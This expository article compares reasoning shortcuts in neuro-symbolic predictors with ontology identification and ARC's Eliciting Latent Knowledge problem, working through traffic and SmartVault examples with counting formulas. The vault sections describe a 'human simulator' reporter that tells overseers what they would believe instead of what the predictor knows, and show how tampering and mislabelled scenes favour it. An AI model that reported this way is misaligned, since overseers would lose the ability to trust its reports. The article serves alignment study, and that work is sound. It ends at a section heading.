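# Unintended concept groundings as a small-scale model of ontology identification

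## Background: right answers from wrongly grounded concepts

In artificial intelligence, a concept is a discrete, named variable, such as "pedestrian", that a model computes from its input and then reasons with. A concept's grounding is the link the model has learned between that variable and what is in the input. The grounding is unintended when the variable named "pedestrian" tracks something other than pedestrians, which can happen even if all the model's final answers are correct.

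Two groups of researchers have encountered this problem in different forms. In neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules, researchers call an unintended grounding a reasoning shortcut if it still gives the right answer on all the training data. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, work on a larger, related problem called ontology identification. An ontology here is the set of things and properties a model uses to represent the world, and identifying it means finding which parts of an AI's model correspond to given human concepts. The neuro-symbolic problem is attractive as a model of ontology identification because it is small enough to write out on paper.

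### How a neuro-symbolic predictor works

A neuro-symbolic predictor has two parts. The concept extractor, written *f*, is a neural network that takes a raw input, such as a photograph from a dashboard camera, and outputs values for a list of concepts. It has to be trained on data because nobody can specify by hand which patterns of pixels make a pedestrian. The inference layer, written *β*, derives the final answer, or label, from the concept values using rules that people wrote beforehand.

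Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain the design with a driving task simplified from BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images. Two concepts matter in it: whether there is a red light and whether there is a pedestrian. The rule is to stop if either is present, and otherwise to go. (Their version has a third concept, a green light, but the rule makes no use of it.)

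The extractor usually outputs probabilities. Suppose for one image it gives 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, and treats the two as independent. A common kind of inference layer then computes the probability of "stop" by adding the probabilities of all concept combinations for which the rule yields "stop". A red light alone has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, a pedestrian alone 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and both together 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so "stop" gets 0.92. Training adjusts *f* to raise the probability of the correct label across the training images, while *β* stays fixed.

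The only supervision is the label, which records that the right action for this image was to stop, but not why. Labelling the concepts as well would take much more work, and developers typically don't do it. The extractor can therefore use the variable named "red light" for anything, as long as the final action is right. For example, swapping the two numbers above, so that the red light gets 0.2 and the pedestrian 0.9, leaves the probability of "stop" at 0.92.

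### The car and the ambulance

Suppose an extractor has swapped the two concepts completely, so that it reports every red light as a pedestrian and every pedestrian as a red light. This never causes a mistake under the traffic rule. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) ask what happens when such an extractor is reused in an autonomous ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency but must still stop for a pedestrian. The table shows how the swapped extractor behaves in both jobs.

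| In the scene | Swapped extractor reports | Car: correct action | Car: actual action | Ambulance in an emergency: correct action | Ambulance in an emergency: actual action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | go | go | go | go |
| red light only | pedestrian only | stop | stop | go | stop |
| pedestrian only | red light only | stop | stop | stop | **go** |
| both | both | stop | stop | stop | stop |

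The ambulance waits at an empty crossing, which is only a nuisance, but it also drives at a person. The two tasks use the same extractor and differ only in the rule.

Other confusions besides a swap have this property. An extractor might report red lights correctly but also report every pedestrian as a red light, so that its "pedestrian" variable never fires. The car would again act correctly in all four situations, but in an emergency the ambulance would not stop for anyone, even a person standing under a red light.

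The same thing happens in arithmetic when a predictor is trained on pairs of handwritten digits labeled only with their sums. If the training set consists of 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, an extractor that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

These are all reasoning shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues informally define a reasoning shortcut as a case where the predictor's labels are accurate and comply with the rules, but it reaches them by grounding its concepts incorrectly. Under the stricter definition in the 2023 paper, a shortcut scores as well on the training set as any setting of the model could, yet fails to match the true concepts. This distinguishes shortcuts from concepts that are merely bad, which would lower the score and could be repaired by better optimisation or more examples.

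### Why the ordinary checks miss it

Label accuracy cannot distinguish the intended extractor from the swapped one. Both lead to the same action on every image, so they have the same accuracy and training loss. A held-out test set does not help either if it comes from the same source as the training data and also has only labels.

A model can obey correct and complete rules and still have the wrong concepts. In the example, the rule "stop if either is present" treats the two concepts symmetrically. It restricts which combinations of concept values may go with which action, but not which variable stands for which thing in the street. The rule contains no error, so inspecting it would not reveal the problem.

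More data would not fix the problem either. The table has only four situations, and a training set that includes all four already covers every combination of the two concepts. More photographs would fall into the same four rows, and in each row the swapped model correctly stops or goes. This is the biggest difference from ordinary supervised learning, where one can reasonably expect enough clean examples to determine what the model has to learn.

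Shortcuts are also easy to overlook because people expect symbols to work as they do in a conventional logic program, where a symbol means whatever the programmer uses it to mean. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a programmer who sets aside ten symbols for the left digit of a sum and ten for the right. A neural network trained underneath that program may well use the first ten for the right digit and the other ten for the left, which leaves the sums unchanged but makes the names in the code wrong.

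Wrongly grounded concepts do not matter if the car's owner wants only correct driving decisions under the same rule and in the same kind of traffic, according to the 2026 overview. They do harm when somebody relies on the concepts themselves, as in the ambulance case. An engineer who reads the concepts to explain why the car stopped for a pedestrian will find "red light" and report a cause that was not in the scene. Formal verification is also affected, because a proof that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true establishes nothing about people on the road if the variable tracks traffic lights. This last problem seems to me too easily overlooked, since people use proofs when they want to be certain.

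A shortcut can arise only if the rules allow the correct label to follow from wrong concept values and the extractor is flexible enough to learn the wrong mapping. Even then, training may learn the intended grounding instead. Marconato and colleagues cite many studies in which predictors trained in the standard way learned shortcuts on benchmark tasks, but they acknowledge that it is hard to tell how often this happens in real applications.

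### Ontological crises and diamonds

The alignment problem began as a question about goals. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) asked what happens to an agent's goal if programmers define it in terms of the agent's current model of the world and the agent then adopts a better model. His example is an agent that uses classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal is ultimately about atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all, so it is unclear how the agent should score any state of the world. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

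De Blanc's remedy was to translate states of the new ontology into states of the old one with a map *φ*. The agent can then score a new state by translating it and applying its original utility function *U* to the result. He chose *φ* using only the structure of the two models, ignoring the names of the states, so that each model's predictions about the effects of actions and the readings of sensors would, once translated, match the other's as closely as possible. He tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor of four squares, and which discovers that the corridor has five. In the best of ten runs, his program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split the middle square about evenly between the two old inner squares, so the agent still heads for the right end. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and computationally intractable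 for large ontologies.

He also considered avoiding the problem by defining the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. He rejected this because inputs are only a proxy for what people care about, and an agent may try to manipulate a proxy.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, posed the problem of specifying an agent that would, given vast computing power, create as much diamond as possible. He chose diamond because it can be defined precisely in physical terms, as carbon atoms each covalently bound to four others. The article *Ontology identification problem* on Arbital, a website that hosted explanations of alignment problems, distinguishes two obstacles that remain even with this definition. People might be wrong about what carbon atoms are ultimately made of, or they might know exactly what a diamond is but not know where the agent's model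 represents diamonds.

The representation obstacle is the one that bears on trained neural networks. A program might predict a webcam's output extremely well. People could interpret its predictions, because these have to match the bits the camera sends. The program may also contain an atomically detailed model of the room, but nobody would know the model's format or how to count the diamonds in it. Rewarding an agent for pictures of diamonds would produce pictures rather than diamonds. According to Arbital, this problem is likely to arise early, because an agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers any new physics.

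### The vault and its two reporters

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) restated the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) for models trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network step by step to reduce its errors. Its example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that an AI operates to protect a diamond. The core of the AI is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the forecast video looks good, and the system searches for actions whose forecasts they would approve.

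Many of those action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so the judges can rely only on the video. A sequence that lets a thief replace the diamond with a convincing fake, or put a screen in front of the camera, can produce a video as reassuring as one in which the diamond is safe. If a predictor forecasts that video correctly because it has modelled the tampering, its internal state must represent the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a system to report such facts, even when humans cannot check them.

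The natural approach is to attach a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People provide its training answers, but only for scenes simple enough for them to be confident about what happened. For instance, a weak AI could run the vault, so that any tampering would be clumsy and obvious. The hope is that a reporter that learns to answer correctly in these scenes will also answer correctly in scenes that nobody understands.

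Christiano and colleagues test this hope on a simplified case in which the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. One can use it to infer the probable values of unobserved variables from observed ones. The human's net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

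The desired reporter is the direct translator, which computes each human variable as a function of the predictor's variables. In this case, it goes through the points in space, finds the diamond and checks which of the human's descriptions fits the diamond's location. It answers according to what the predictor represents as true.

The reporter to worry about is the human simulator. It takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, works out what a person would believe after seeing them, and answers with that.

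In the training scenes, people understand everything that happens, so what they would believe matches what actually happened. The two reporters therefore give identical answers and have identical loss, and Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which one gradient descent would find. Mistakes in the human answers would favor the wrong reporter, the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes and the direct translator does not. Christiano and colleagues assume perfect answers for most of their analysis, but even then the loss does not distinguish the two reporters.

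The two reporters give different answers only outside the training scenes. ARC's later *ELK prize results* describes a pair of worlds with the same camera view. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both, since a person would see the same thing. The direct translator can give different answers if the predictor distinguishes the two worlds.

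Christiano and colleagues use the name "ontology identification" for a special case of ELK, in which the predictor does inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human's, and the main challenge is working out how. They credit de Blanc's paper as the first write-up of the problem that they know of. Their version is narrower than the older discussions because they ask only for correct answers to plain questions, such as whether the diamond has left the room, and leave out borderline cases of the kind Arbital raises, such as whether carbon-14 should count as carbon. They say they are unsure how much of ELK this special case makes up, and estimate anywhere from 5% to 50% of the remaining difficulty.

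The vault is a much larger problem than the crossroads, and no published paper seems to have fully worked out how the two correspond. But an investigator who has only the training answers is in the same position in both, because the swapped extractor passes every test based on the traffic labels and the human simulator passes every test based on people's answers. The question is how to find a grounding that agrees with ours on all the training data but differs where it matters, such as when a person is in front of the ambulance or the diamond is only on the screen.

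## How the small problem corresponds to the large one

The table matches the parts of the crossroads example to the parts of the vault example. This matching is an interpretation based on the definitions in the two literatures, and some rows fit better than others.

| | Driving predictor | SmartVault |
|---|---|---|
| What there is to report | the true concepts, red light and pedestrian | the predictor's latent state, such as what it represents at each point in space |
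| What training adjusts | the concept extractor *f* | the reporter |
| The training signal | the label, "stop" or "go" | a person's answer, "yes" or "no" |
| What links concepts to that signal | the inference layer *β*, a written rule | the person's own reasoning, which nobody has written down |
| Where training reaches | the support, meaning the concept combinations that occur in the data | the scenes that people can judge |
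| Intended solution | the identity, which reports each concept as it is | the direct translator |
| Unintended solution that fits | a reasoning shortcut, such as the swap | the human simulator |
| Where the two solutions differ | the ambulance in an emergency | tampering that people cannot see |

The extractor corresponds closely to the reporter, since each is a learned function that attaches human words to something much richer than the words. The extractor starts from pixels, while the reporter starts from the internal state of a network that has already learned to forecast. Christiano and colleagues picture the reporter as a second output "head" on the predictor, sharing all the computation the predictor uses to infer what is happening. A correct extractor's output therefore matches the street, whereas a direct translator's output matches what the predictor represents. If the predictor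 is wrong about the diamond, the direct translator should repeat the error.

The training signals match less well. A "stop" label doesn't specify whether there was a red light, a pedestrian or both, whereas a person who answers "Is the diamond in the room?" is labelling the concept itself. Neuro-symbolic researchers would call this concept supervision, which is laborious to collect and which driving predictors usually go without. The reporter receives it, but only for scenes that people can judge.

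An equation makes the difference clearer. Write *g*(*x*) for the true concept values in an input *x*. Marconato and colleagues state a theorem that a predictor using the correct rules reaches the highest possible likelihood exactly when

*β*(*f*(*x*)) = *β*(*g*(*x*))

for essentially every input that can occur in the data. At the crossroads, *β* sends three of the four concept combinations to "stop", so the equation leaves *f* a choice even on the training photographs. When the question is about the concept itself, *β* changes nothing, and the equation becomes *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*). The answers then settle the concept completely on the training scenes and not at all anywhere else. So the car's concepts are ambiguous because of its rule, and the vault's because of its limited support.

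Shortcuts also arise in neuro-symbolic tasks when the training data covers too few cases. The sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 allow misreadings only because there are so few of them. Adding 3 + 3 = 6 and 4 + 4 = 8 forces an extractor that reads each digit separately to read 3 as 3 and 4 as 4, and the original sums then fix 2 and 5. The vault is closer to this case than to the car, where no number of extra photographs would remove the shortcut.

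### A vault with four states

Suppose that only two facts about the vault matter: whether the diamond is present and whether someone has tampered with the camera. Suppose also that tampering always makes the diamond appear present. The camera then shows a diamond in three of the four states. Two of those three states are the worlds with identical camera views that the Alignment Research Center described.

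If the training scenes contain no tampering, they cover two of the four states. People correctly answer "yes" in one and "no" in the other. A reporter that answers yes or no in every state could follow any of 2⁴ = 16 answer functions. Training fixes two of the four answers, so 2² = 4 functions fit the training data perfectly.

| State | Camera shows | "Diamond" | "Diamond or tampering" | "Diamond and no tampering" | "Exactly one of the two" |
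|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diamond present, no tampering | diamond | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| diamond gone, no tampering | empty room | no | no | no | no |
| diamond present, tampering | diamond | yes | yes | no | no |
| diamond gone, tampering | diamond | no | **yes** | no | **yes** |

"Diamond" corresponds to the direct translator. "Diamond or tampering" corresponds to the human simulator, since it amounts to "the camera shows a diamond". It has the same logical form as the car's shortcut, in which "red light" is true when there is a red light or a pedestrian.

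"Diamond and no tampering" raises an alarm whenever someone has tampered with the camera, even if the diamond is safe, though a cautious owner might not mind. "Exactly one of the two" is useless, and a designer would probably never think to test for it, but it fits the training answers as well as the others do.

The human simulator is the only one of these functions that gives the same answer in all three states where the camera shows a diamond, so only it could work from the video alone. The others work only if the predictor represents tampering somewhere, which is an assumption of ELK.

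A second camera is an obvious precaution, and it gives eight states instead of four. Suppose the training scenes now include tampering with one camera but never with both. If the diamond is gone and only one camera has been tampered with, the two views disagree and people can work out what happened, so they answer correctly in six of the eight states. The training scenes don't include the two states in which a thief has tampered with both cameras, so four functions still fit. The human simulator is now "diamond, or tampering with both cameras".

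Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors are worth having but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat them all. They also consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it.

### When people mislabel the tampered scenes

Adding tampered scenes to the training set does not solve the problem in this vault, because people cannot see the tampering. They answer "yes" in these scenes whether the diamond is safe or missing, which is wrong when it is missing, and the only function that fits all their answers is "diamond or tampering". If they correctly answered "yes" for the safe diamond and "no" for the missing one, the direct translator would be the only function that fits.

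Even a few such scenes can nearly double the loss of the reporter we want, the direct translator. Suppose that in 20 scenes out of 10,000 (0.2%), the vault is empty but a convincing fake view hides this, and that each reporter gives its own answer a probability of 0.99. The human simulator agrees with every label, and its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label) is about 0.010. The direct translator disagrees with the 20 mistaken labels, and its average loss is about 0.019.

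This cannot happen in the standard theory of reasoning shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues assume completeness, which means that labels depend on the input only through the true concepts and that the rules link those concepts to labels correctly. The intended extractor then always satisfies the equation above, because substituting *g* for *f* makes the two sides identical. A wrong grounding can do as well as the intended one but no better. In the vault a wrong grounding can do better, which is the first serious limit of the comparison.

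One could restore the assumption by treating each label as a record of what the person believed. The inference layer would then contain the rule that people believe there is a diamond if there is a diamond or tampering. The labels would follow from the true concepts through this correct rule, so the intended grounding would fit perfectly again. However, the rule has the same form as "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian", so an extractor that swaps "diamond" and "tampering" would fit just as well. Even a perfect account of human error would leave the vault example with the same ambiguity as the crossroads example, and nobody has such an account for complicated scenes.

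Human mistakes favor the simulator only if it can predict them. It cannot predict when a person will occasionally press the wrong button, so it does no better than the direct translator on those mistakes. A crude simulator can even do worse. Suppose the diamond is gone in 100 tampered scenes and the tampering convinces people in 30 of them. The direct translator disagrees with people in 30 scenes, and the crude simulator "diamond or tampering" disagrees with them in 70. A simulator that can also tell convincing tampering from clumsy tampering disagrees with them in none. Human error therefore favors an accurate model of people, which may be hard to learn.

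### What else the small problem takes for granted

Christiano and colleagues' defense of their own simplifications also applies to this one. They don't expect a real network to reason entirely by inference in a Bayes net, but it might reason that way about some things some of the time, and that case is a counterexample to any training strategy that would fail in it. They also think it would be strange for a strategy to succeed with messy, realistic predictors and fail with a tidy one. By the same reasoning, failure in a four-state vault can count against a proposal, but success there can't do much to support it, because the vault leaves out several things that make the large problem hard.

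Designers of neuro-symbolic systems choose the concepts and their possible values in advance. The true and learned concepts take values from the same finite set, so it is easy to define a remapping *α* from true to reported values and to list every possible one. In ELK, people know their own concepts but not the predictor's. *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists arbitrarily severe mismatches between people's ontology and the predictor's among the features that make ELK particularly hard.

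A mismatch can also make a correct answer uninformative. Before mineralogists distinguished jadeite from nephrite in the nineteenth century, people called both jade. Suppose a predictor of that time already made the distinction and predicted that a process would turn the jadeite in a vault into nephrite. A good translator would answer "yes" when asked if the jade was still there. The answer would be true in the language of the day, but it would leave out a change the owner might care about very much. This cannot happen at the crossroads because the model's vocabulary is no finer than the designer's.

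A large predictor may also have no internal counterpart of a given human concept. As an extreme case, a giant lookup table that lists the right forecast for every input would contain no representation of a diamond for a reporter to find. No such table could fit in the universe, but the example shows that good forecasts alone do not guarantee a translatable concept. Some concepts seem more likely to have a counterpart than others. A predictor that models the physical world well might plausibly have something like our concept of an electron, but it might have no use for "easy to understand", which depends on who is doing the understanding. Alignment researchers disagree about how many human concepts are natural enough for a strong AI to share. The neuro-symbolic problem provides no evidence on this question, because the designers of neuro-symbolic systems build in the shared vocabulary.

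Designers also supply the rules. In the crossroads example, anyone can read *β* and work out which confusions it permits, although some neuro-symbolic systems learn their rules too, which adds ambiguity. The nearest counterpart to these rules in ELK is the reasoning that takes a person from a video to an answer. To predict where a human simulator would go wrong, an investigator would have to know when people are fooled, and the most important cases are those that people don't notice.

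The wrong solutions also differ in complexity. A swapped extractor is no more complex than a correct one, since it recognizes the same two things and exchanges their names. A human simulator has to reproduce human inference, which could count against it if people are complicated, or in its favor if translating the predictor's ontology is more complicated still. Even a very long translation might be short compared with the predictor, in which case learning both together might not be much harder than learning the predictor alone. Because the swap is symmetric, the small problem doesn't help determine whether the simulator or the translation is simpler.

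Perhaps the most important practical difference is that people can check the small problem. Marconato and colleagues also assume that each input determines its true concepts with certainty, which they call extrapolability, and note that this holds for the driving task and for sums of handwritten digits. A person who looks at the photograph can see whether there is a pedestrian, so a developer who suspects a shortcut can pay for labels and find out. In the vault, three states produce the same video, so people watching it can't tell which state is the real one, however much the developers pay them. The developers need the reporter because they can't do this check themselves.

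### Interpretations that make every answer true

An argument from mathematical logic suggests that it would not be enough to exclude human simulators and guarantee that the reporter only translates.

We can treat people's answers as a set of sentences and the predictor's internal state as a collection of objects. The reporter is then a dictionary that assigns each word to something in that collection. In logic, a sentence is true only relative to an interpretation of its words, and an interpretation that makes every sentence in a set true is called a model of the set. Training searches for a dictionary that makes people's sentences true. There are usually many, and only the intended one links "diamond" to the predictor's representation of diamonds. A scrambled dictionary might link "diamond" to the representation of eggs and reassign the other words so that the sentences stay true.

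A reporter with the wrong definitions for its terms can still read the predictor's state accurately, and its statements are true under those definitions. Truth in this sense is easy to achieve, because every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has a model, an interpretation that makes them all true.

A reporter that uses a dictionary can also be a human simulator. If the predictor contains a model of human beliefs, the dictionary can link "the diamond is in the room" to the part of the network that represents people believing it. Alternatively, the reporter could use a different dictionary for each scene, selected to make the expected answer true. Both reporters count as translators, but they report what people would believe.

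The swapped extractor is a small example of a scrambled interpretation. The sentence "the car stops if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian" stays true when "red light" and "pedestrian" are swapped, and so does everything that follows logically from it.

More answers eliminate the scrambled dictionaries that fit by chance. As a rough illustration, suppose a network has a million internal features, each of which is on or off like an independent coin toss. With 20 yes-or-no answers, a given feature matches all of them with probability 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so we should expect about one accidental match. If the reporter can combine two features, answering "yes" when exactly one is on, there are about 500 billion possible pairs, and roughly 477,000 of them should match. With 60 answers, the expected number of matching pairs falls below one millionth.

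More answers of the same kind do not rule out an interpretation that fits for a structural reason. The swap fits every traffic label because the rule is symmetric, and "diamond or tampering" fits every answer about an untampered scene because it agrees with "diamond" there. A preference for simple dictionaries would not obviously rule out either interpretation, since both are about as simple as the intended ones. Exact symmetries are probably rarer in a detailed model of the physical world than in a traffic rule, so varied questions should break many of them. Varied questions don't help with a reporter that has learned to track human belief, since it would give the expected answers to those too.

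Hilary Putnam made the general argument about human language in *Models and Reality* (1980) and *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He considered exchanging all the objects in the world with one another in any one-to-one way. If each name then refers to whatever replaced its old bearer, and each predicate applies to the replacements of the things it used to apply to, every sentence keeps its truth value. Putnam showed that "a cat is on a mat" could be about cherries and trees and still be true in exactly the same circumstances. If so, the truth of our sentences cannot by itself determine what our words refer to.

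One reply is that causes fix reference, since cats, not cherries, lead us to say "cat". Putnam answered that a causal theory of reference is just more theory, and that we can reinterpret the word "cause" like any other. David Lewis objected in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that the constraint limits which interpretations are correct whether or not anybody states it, so it doesn't work by being one more sentence we accept. Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, and that words refer to the natural ones as far as the rest of our usage allows.

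Machine learning is in a better position than philosophy here, because developers can impose such constraints from outside. A penalty on complicated reporters, or a limit on which parts of the predictor a reporter may read, changes which dictionary training finds. The reporter cannot reinterpret such a constraint as it could a sentence added to the training set. Some researchers would go further and train the reporter on the judgments of people who study the network's internals. Putnam's argument still applies to training on answers alone, because even correct answers cannot single out one interpretation if many interpretations agree on all of them.

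Neuro-symbolic researchers describe their problem in similar terms. Marconato and colleagues treat reasoning shortcuts as failures of symbol grounding, and they cite a 1990 paper by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad on how to connect symbols to the things they stand for. Harnad compared a system of ungrounded symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where each definition just leads to more symbols. A neuro-symbolic predictor does not have this problem, since its concepts depend on pixels, but its symbols can be reliably connected to the world and still be connected to the wrong thing. *ELK Thought Dump*, a collection of ideas about the ELK report, likewise describes semantics, or the ascription of meaning, as the problem at the heart of ELK.

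### Whether easy cases can support a guarantee

Some alignment researchers suspect that no automatic method could solve ontology identification from a limited set of easy cases. Their argument starts with a method that takes a predictor and correct human answers to a yes-or-no question, and returns a reporter that is guaranteed to be safe and to generalize. A safe reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", although it may answer "no" when the truth is "yes". A reporter generalizes if it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. Without this second requirement, a method could memorize the training answers and answer "no" to everything else.

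If such a method existed, one could apply it repeatedly. The reporter's new "yes" answers would be certain to be right, so one could add them to the training set and train another predictor and reporter on the larger set. As long as one could always find a predictor whose computations were useful for a further case, repeating this process would extend even a small guaranteed generalization to all cases.

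The proponents find this implausible because how people revise their concepts in unfamiliar situations depends on what they want. Suppose a surgical robot turned a dog into its mirror image. Its organs would all look healthy, but it would starve on ordinary food because its molecules would have the wrong handedness. Nobody would object if a robot did the same to a diamond. Whether we should still call the dog "healthy" or the diamond "still in the vault" depends on what we value in dogs and diamonds. The training answers were deliberately about plain facts, so it is unclear how a method could have learned what we value from them. The proponents acknowledge that they have not proved this impossible, and they do not claim that people could never identify a network's concepts by studying it piece by piece.

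Critics have found several gaps. Repeating the process works only if a useful predictor is always available for the next case, which in effect assumes that the easy cases already contain the information needed for all the others. The improvements might also keep adding cases forever without reaching most of them. And real guarantees are never absolute. If each round has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance that 1,000 independent rounds are all correct is only about 37%.

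The point about values is also open to doubt. The argument concerns questions with objective answers, so cases in which the concept becomes unclear should have been outside its scope. A reporter could call those cases ambiguous, and a planner could look for a future in which the diamond is unmistakably safe, without ever having to decide what to think about diamonds taken apart and rebuilt atom by atom.

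The strongest criticism seems to be that if two possible truths agree on all the easy cases and disagree about a new one, no method can learn the new answer from the easy cases alone. In the four-state vault, suppose a method receives only the answers from untampered scenes, and any of the four functions that fit them might be the true meaning of the question. A reporter that must never wrongly answer "yes" can then answer "yes" only where all four functions do, which is when the diamond is present and nobody has tampered. This reporter, "diamond and no tampering", is perfectly safe, but it never answers "yes" outside the training cases, so it fails the second requirement.

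The proponents reply that this reasoning would imply that ordinary learning is impossible too. Labelled photographs of cats and dogs are always compatible with some odd question that isn't quite about cats and dogs, yet classifiers learn the distinction. That is fair, but classifiers learn it because training favors some of the compatible questions over others, and it is not clear that this preference would help in the vault. The predictor has to forecast the video, so "the camera shows a diamond" should be at least as easy to find inside it as "the diamond is present".

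## Counting the groundings that fit, and those that would fail later

We can count the groundings that fit the training data before asking which one training will produce. The count requires only the concepts, the rule, and the concept combinations that occur in the data, so it can be done without a trained model. For the crossroads example, the whole calculation fits in a few lines.

The calculation is about the remapping *α*, which gives the concepts an extractor reports for each combination of true concepts. For an existing extractor, one finds *α* by grouping images by their true concepts and averaging the extractor's outputs within each group. If an extractor reports every red light as a pedestrian, its *α* maps "red light only" to "pedestrian only".

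In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues define *α* as a reasoning shortcut if some learnable extractor produces it, it is not the identity, and

*β*(*α*(*g*)) = *β*(*g*) for every *g* in the support.

The left-hand side is the label that follows from the reported concepts, and the right-hand side is the label that follows from the true ones. The equation has to hold only on the support, but *α* can differ from the identity anywhere. So an extractor that reports the correct concepts for every training image still has a shortcut if it reports the wrong ones for a combination that never occurred in training. The human simulator likewise makes mistakes only outside the training scenes.

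### The counting formula

In their 2023 paper on the car and the ambulance, Marconato and colleagues turn this condition into a count. They go through every *α* that gives one definite report for each true combination, and add 1 for each that satisfies the equation:

*N* = Σ_*α* 1[*β*(*α*(*g*)) = *β*(*g*) for every *g* in the support]

The bracketed term is 1 if the equation holds throughout the support and 0 otherwise. *N* includes the intended grounding, so it is at least 1. The 2026 overview subtracts 1 to count only the shortcuts, so its figure for the same task is one lower than the other paper's.

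The formula assumes that labels follow from the true concepts through correct rules (completeness) and that each input determines its true concepts (extrapolability). It also requires the rules to be deterministic, so that each combination of concepts has exactly one correct label. If the training drivers sometimes stopped and sometimes went in the same situation, the formula could miss some optimal extractors. The sum usually runs over every possible *α*, which assumes that the network is flexible enough to learn any of them.

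There is a shorter method when the data includes every combination. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, sort the combinations into groups that share a label. Write *S_y* for the group with label *y* and |*S_y*| for its size. A fitting *α* can send each member of a group to any member of the same group, and these choices are independent, so

*N* = ∏_*y* |*S_y*|^|*S_y*|

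Exactly one grounding fits only if no two combinations share a label. Two concepts give four combinations, but a stop-or-go rule has only two labels, so every such rule leaves some ambiguity. The least ambiguous rules split the combinations evenly, such as "stop if exactly one of the two is present", and even these leave 2² × 2² = 16 groundings. The number grows quickly with more concepts. If the label is whether the number of ones among three bits is odd or even, each label has four combinations, and 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 groundings fit.

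### Twenty-seven groundings for one traffic rule

At the crossroads, "go" is correct only in the "neither" state, and "stop" is correct in the other three. "Neither" has to map to itself, because any other report would make the car stop at an empty crossing. The other three states can each map to any of those three, since they all lead to "stop". This gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 groundings that fit, of which 26 are unintended. There are 4⁴ = 256 possible remappings, so the labels exclude about nine tenths of them.

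The 27 include the complete swap and the grounding that reports every pedestrian as a red light. One of the odder ones reports a red light as a pedestrian, a pedestrian as both, and both as a red light. Another reports "both" whenever there is any reason to stop.

If the training images never show a red light and a pedestrian together, "both" can map to any of the four states, including "neither". "Neither" still has one option and the two single states have three each, so the number of fitting groundings rises to 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36. Nine of these map "both" to "neither", so even the ordinary car, following the rule it was trained with, would drive through a red light at a pedestrian. Three of the 36 are correct for every state in the training images and wrong only about "both".

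### Sorting them by what the ambulance would do

When training covers every state, the car drives perfectly with all 27 groundings, but some are more dangerous than others in the ambulance. In an emergency, the ambulance should stop if and only if there is a pedestrian. The table sorts the reports allowed by the car's labels according to how they affect the ambulance.

| In the scene | Ambulance acts correctly if the report is | Ambulance stops needlessly if the report is | Ambulance drives at a pedestrian if the report is |
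|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | – | – |
| red light only | red light only | pedestrian only, or both | – |
| pedestrian only | pedestrian only, or both | – | red light only |
| both | pedestrian only, or both | – | red light only |

The ambulance is right in every state under 4 groundings, since the first two rows allow one option each and the last two allow two each. Another 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 make it stop needlessly at a red light but never endanger anyone. The remaining 15 make it drive at a pedestrian in at least one state. Three of these make it ignore every pedestrian, six make it ignore only pedestrians who cross where there is no red light, and six make it ignore only those who cross where there is one. The complete swap is one of the groundings that make it ignore a pedestrian where there is no red light.

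Three of the four groundings that work in the ambulance are unintended. They always report a pedestrian when there is one, but they get the red light wrong in some scenes with a pedestrian. For example, one reports "pedestrian only" when there is also a red light.

The same test works for any new task. If *γ* is the new task's rule, a grounding is harmless for that task when

*γ*(*α*(*g*)) = *γ*(*g*) for every *g* that the task can present.

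This is the shortcut equation with a different rule. A grounding passes if it confuses only states that the new rule treats alike. The product formula confirms the count of 4. Together, the car's and the ambulance's rules distinguish each of the states "neither" and "red light only" from every other state, but treat "pedestrian only" and "both" alike, which gives 1 × 1 × 2² = 4.

A grounding is harmless only relative to a list of tasks. If the ambulance service later uses the same extractor to record how often its drivers pass a red light, each of the three unintended groundings that were safe in the ambulance will give wrong figures in some scenes. No unintended grounding is harmless for every task, because if *α* misreports a state *g*, it fails at the task of saying whether the scene is in state *g*. An engineer who knows that an extractor will only be used to drive cars and ambulances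 can accept any of four groundings, but people who want a reporter to answer questions they haven't thought of yet can accept only the intended one.

### When one fitting grounding is enough

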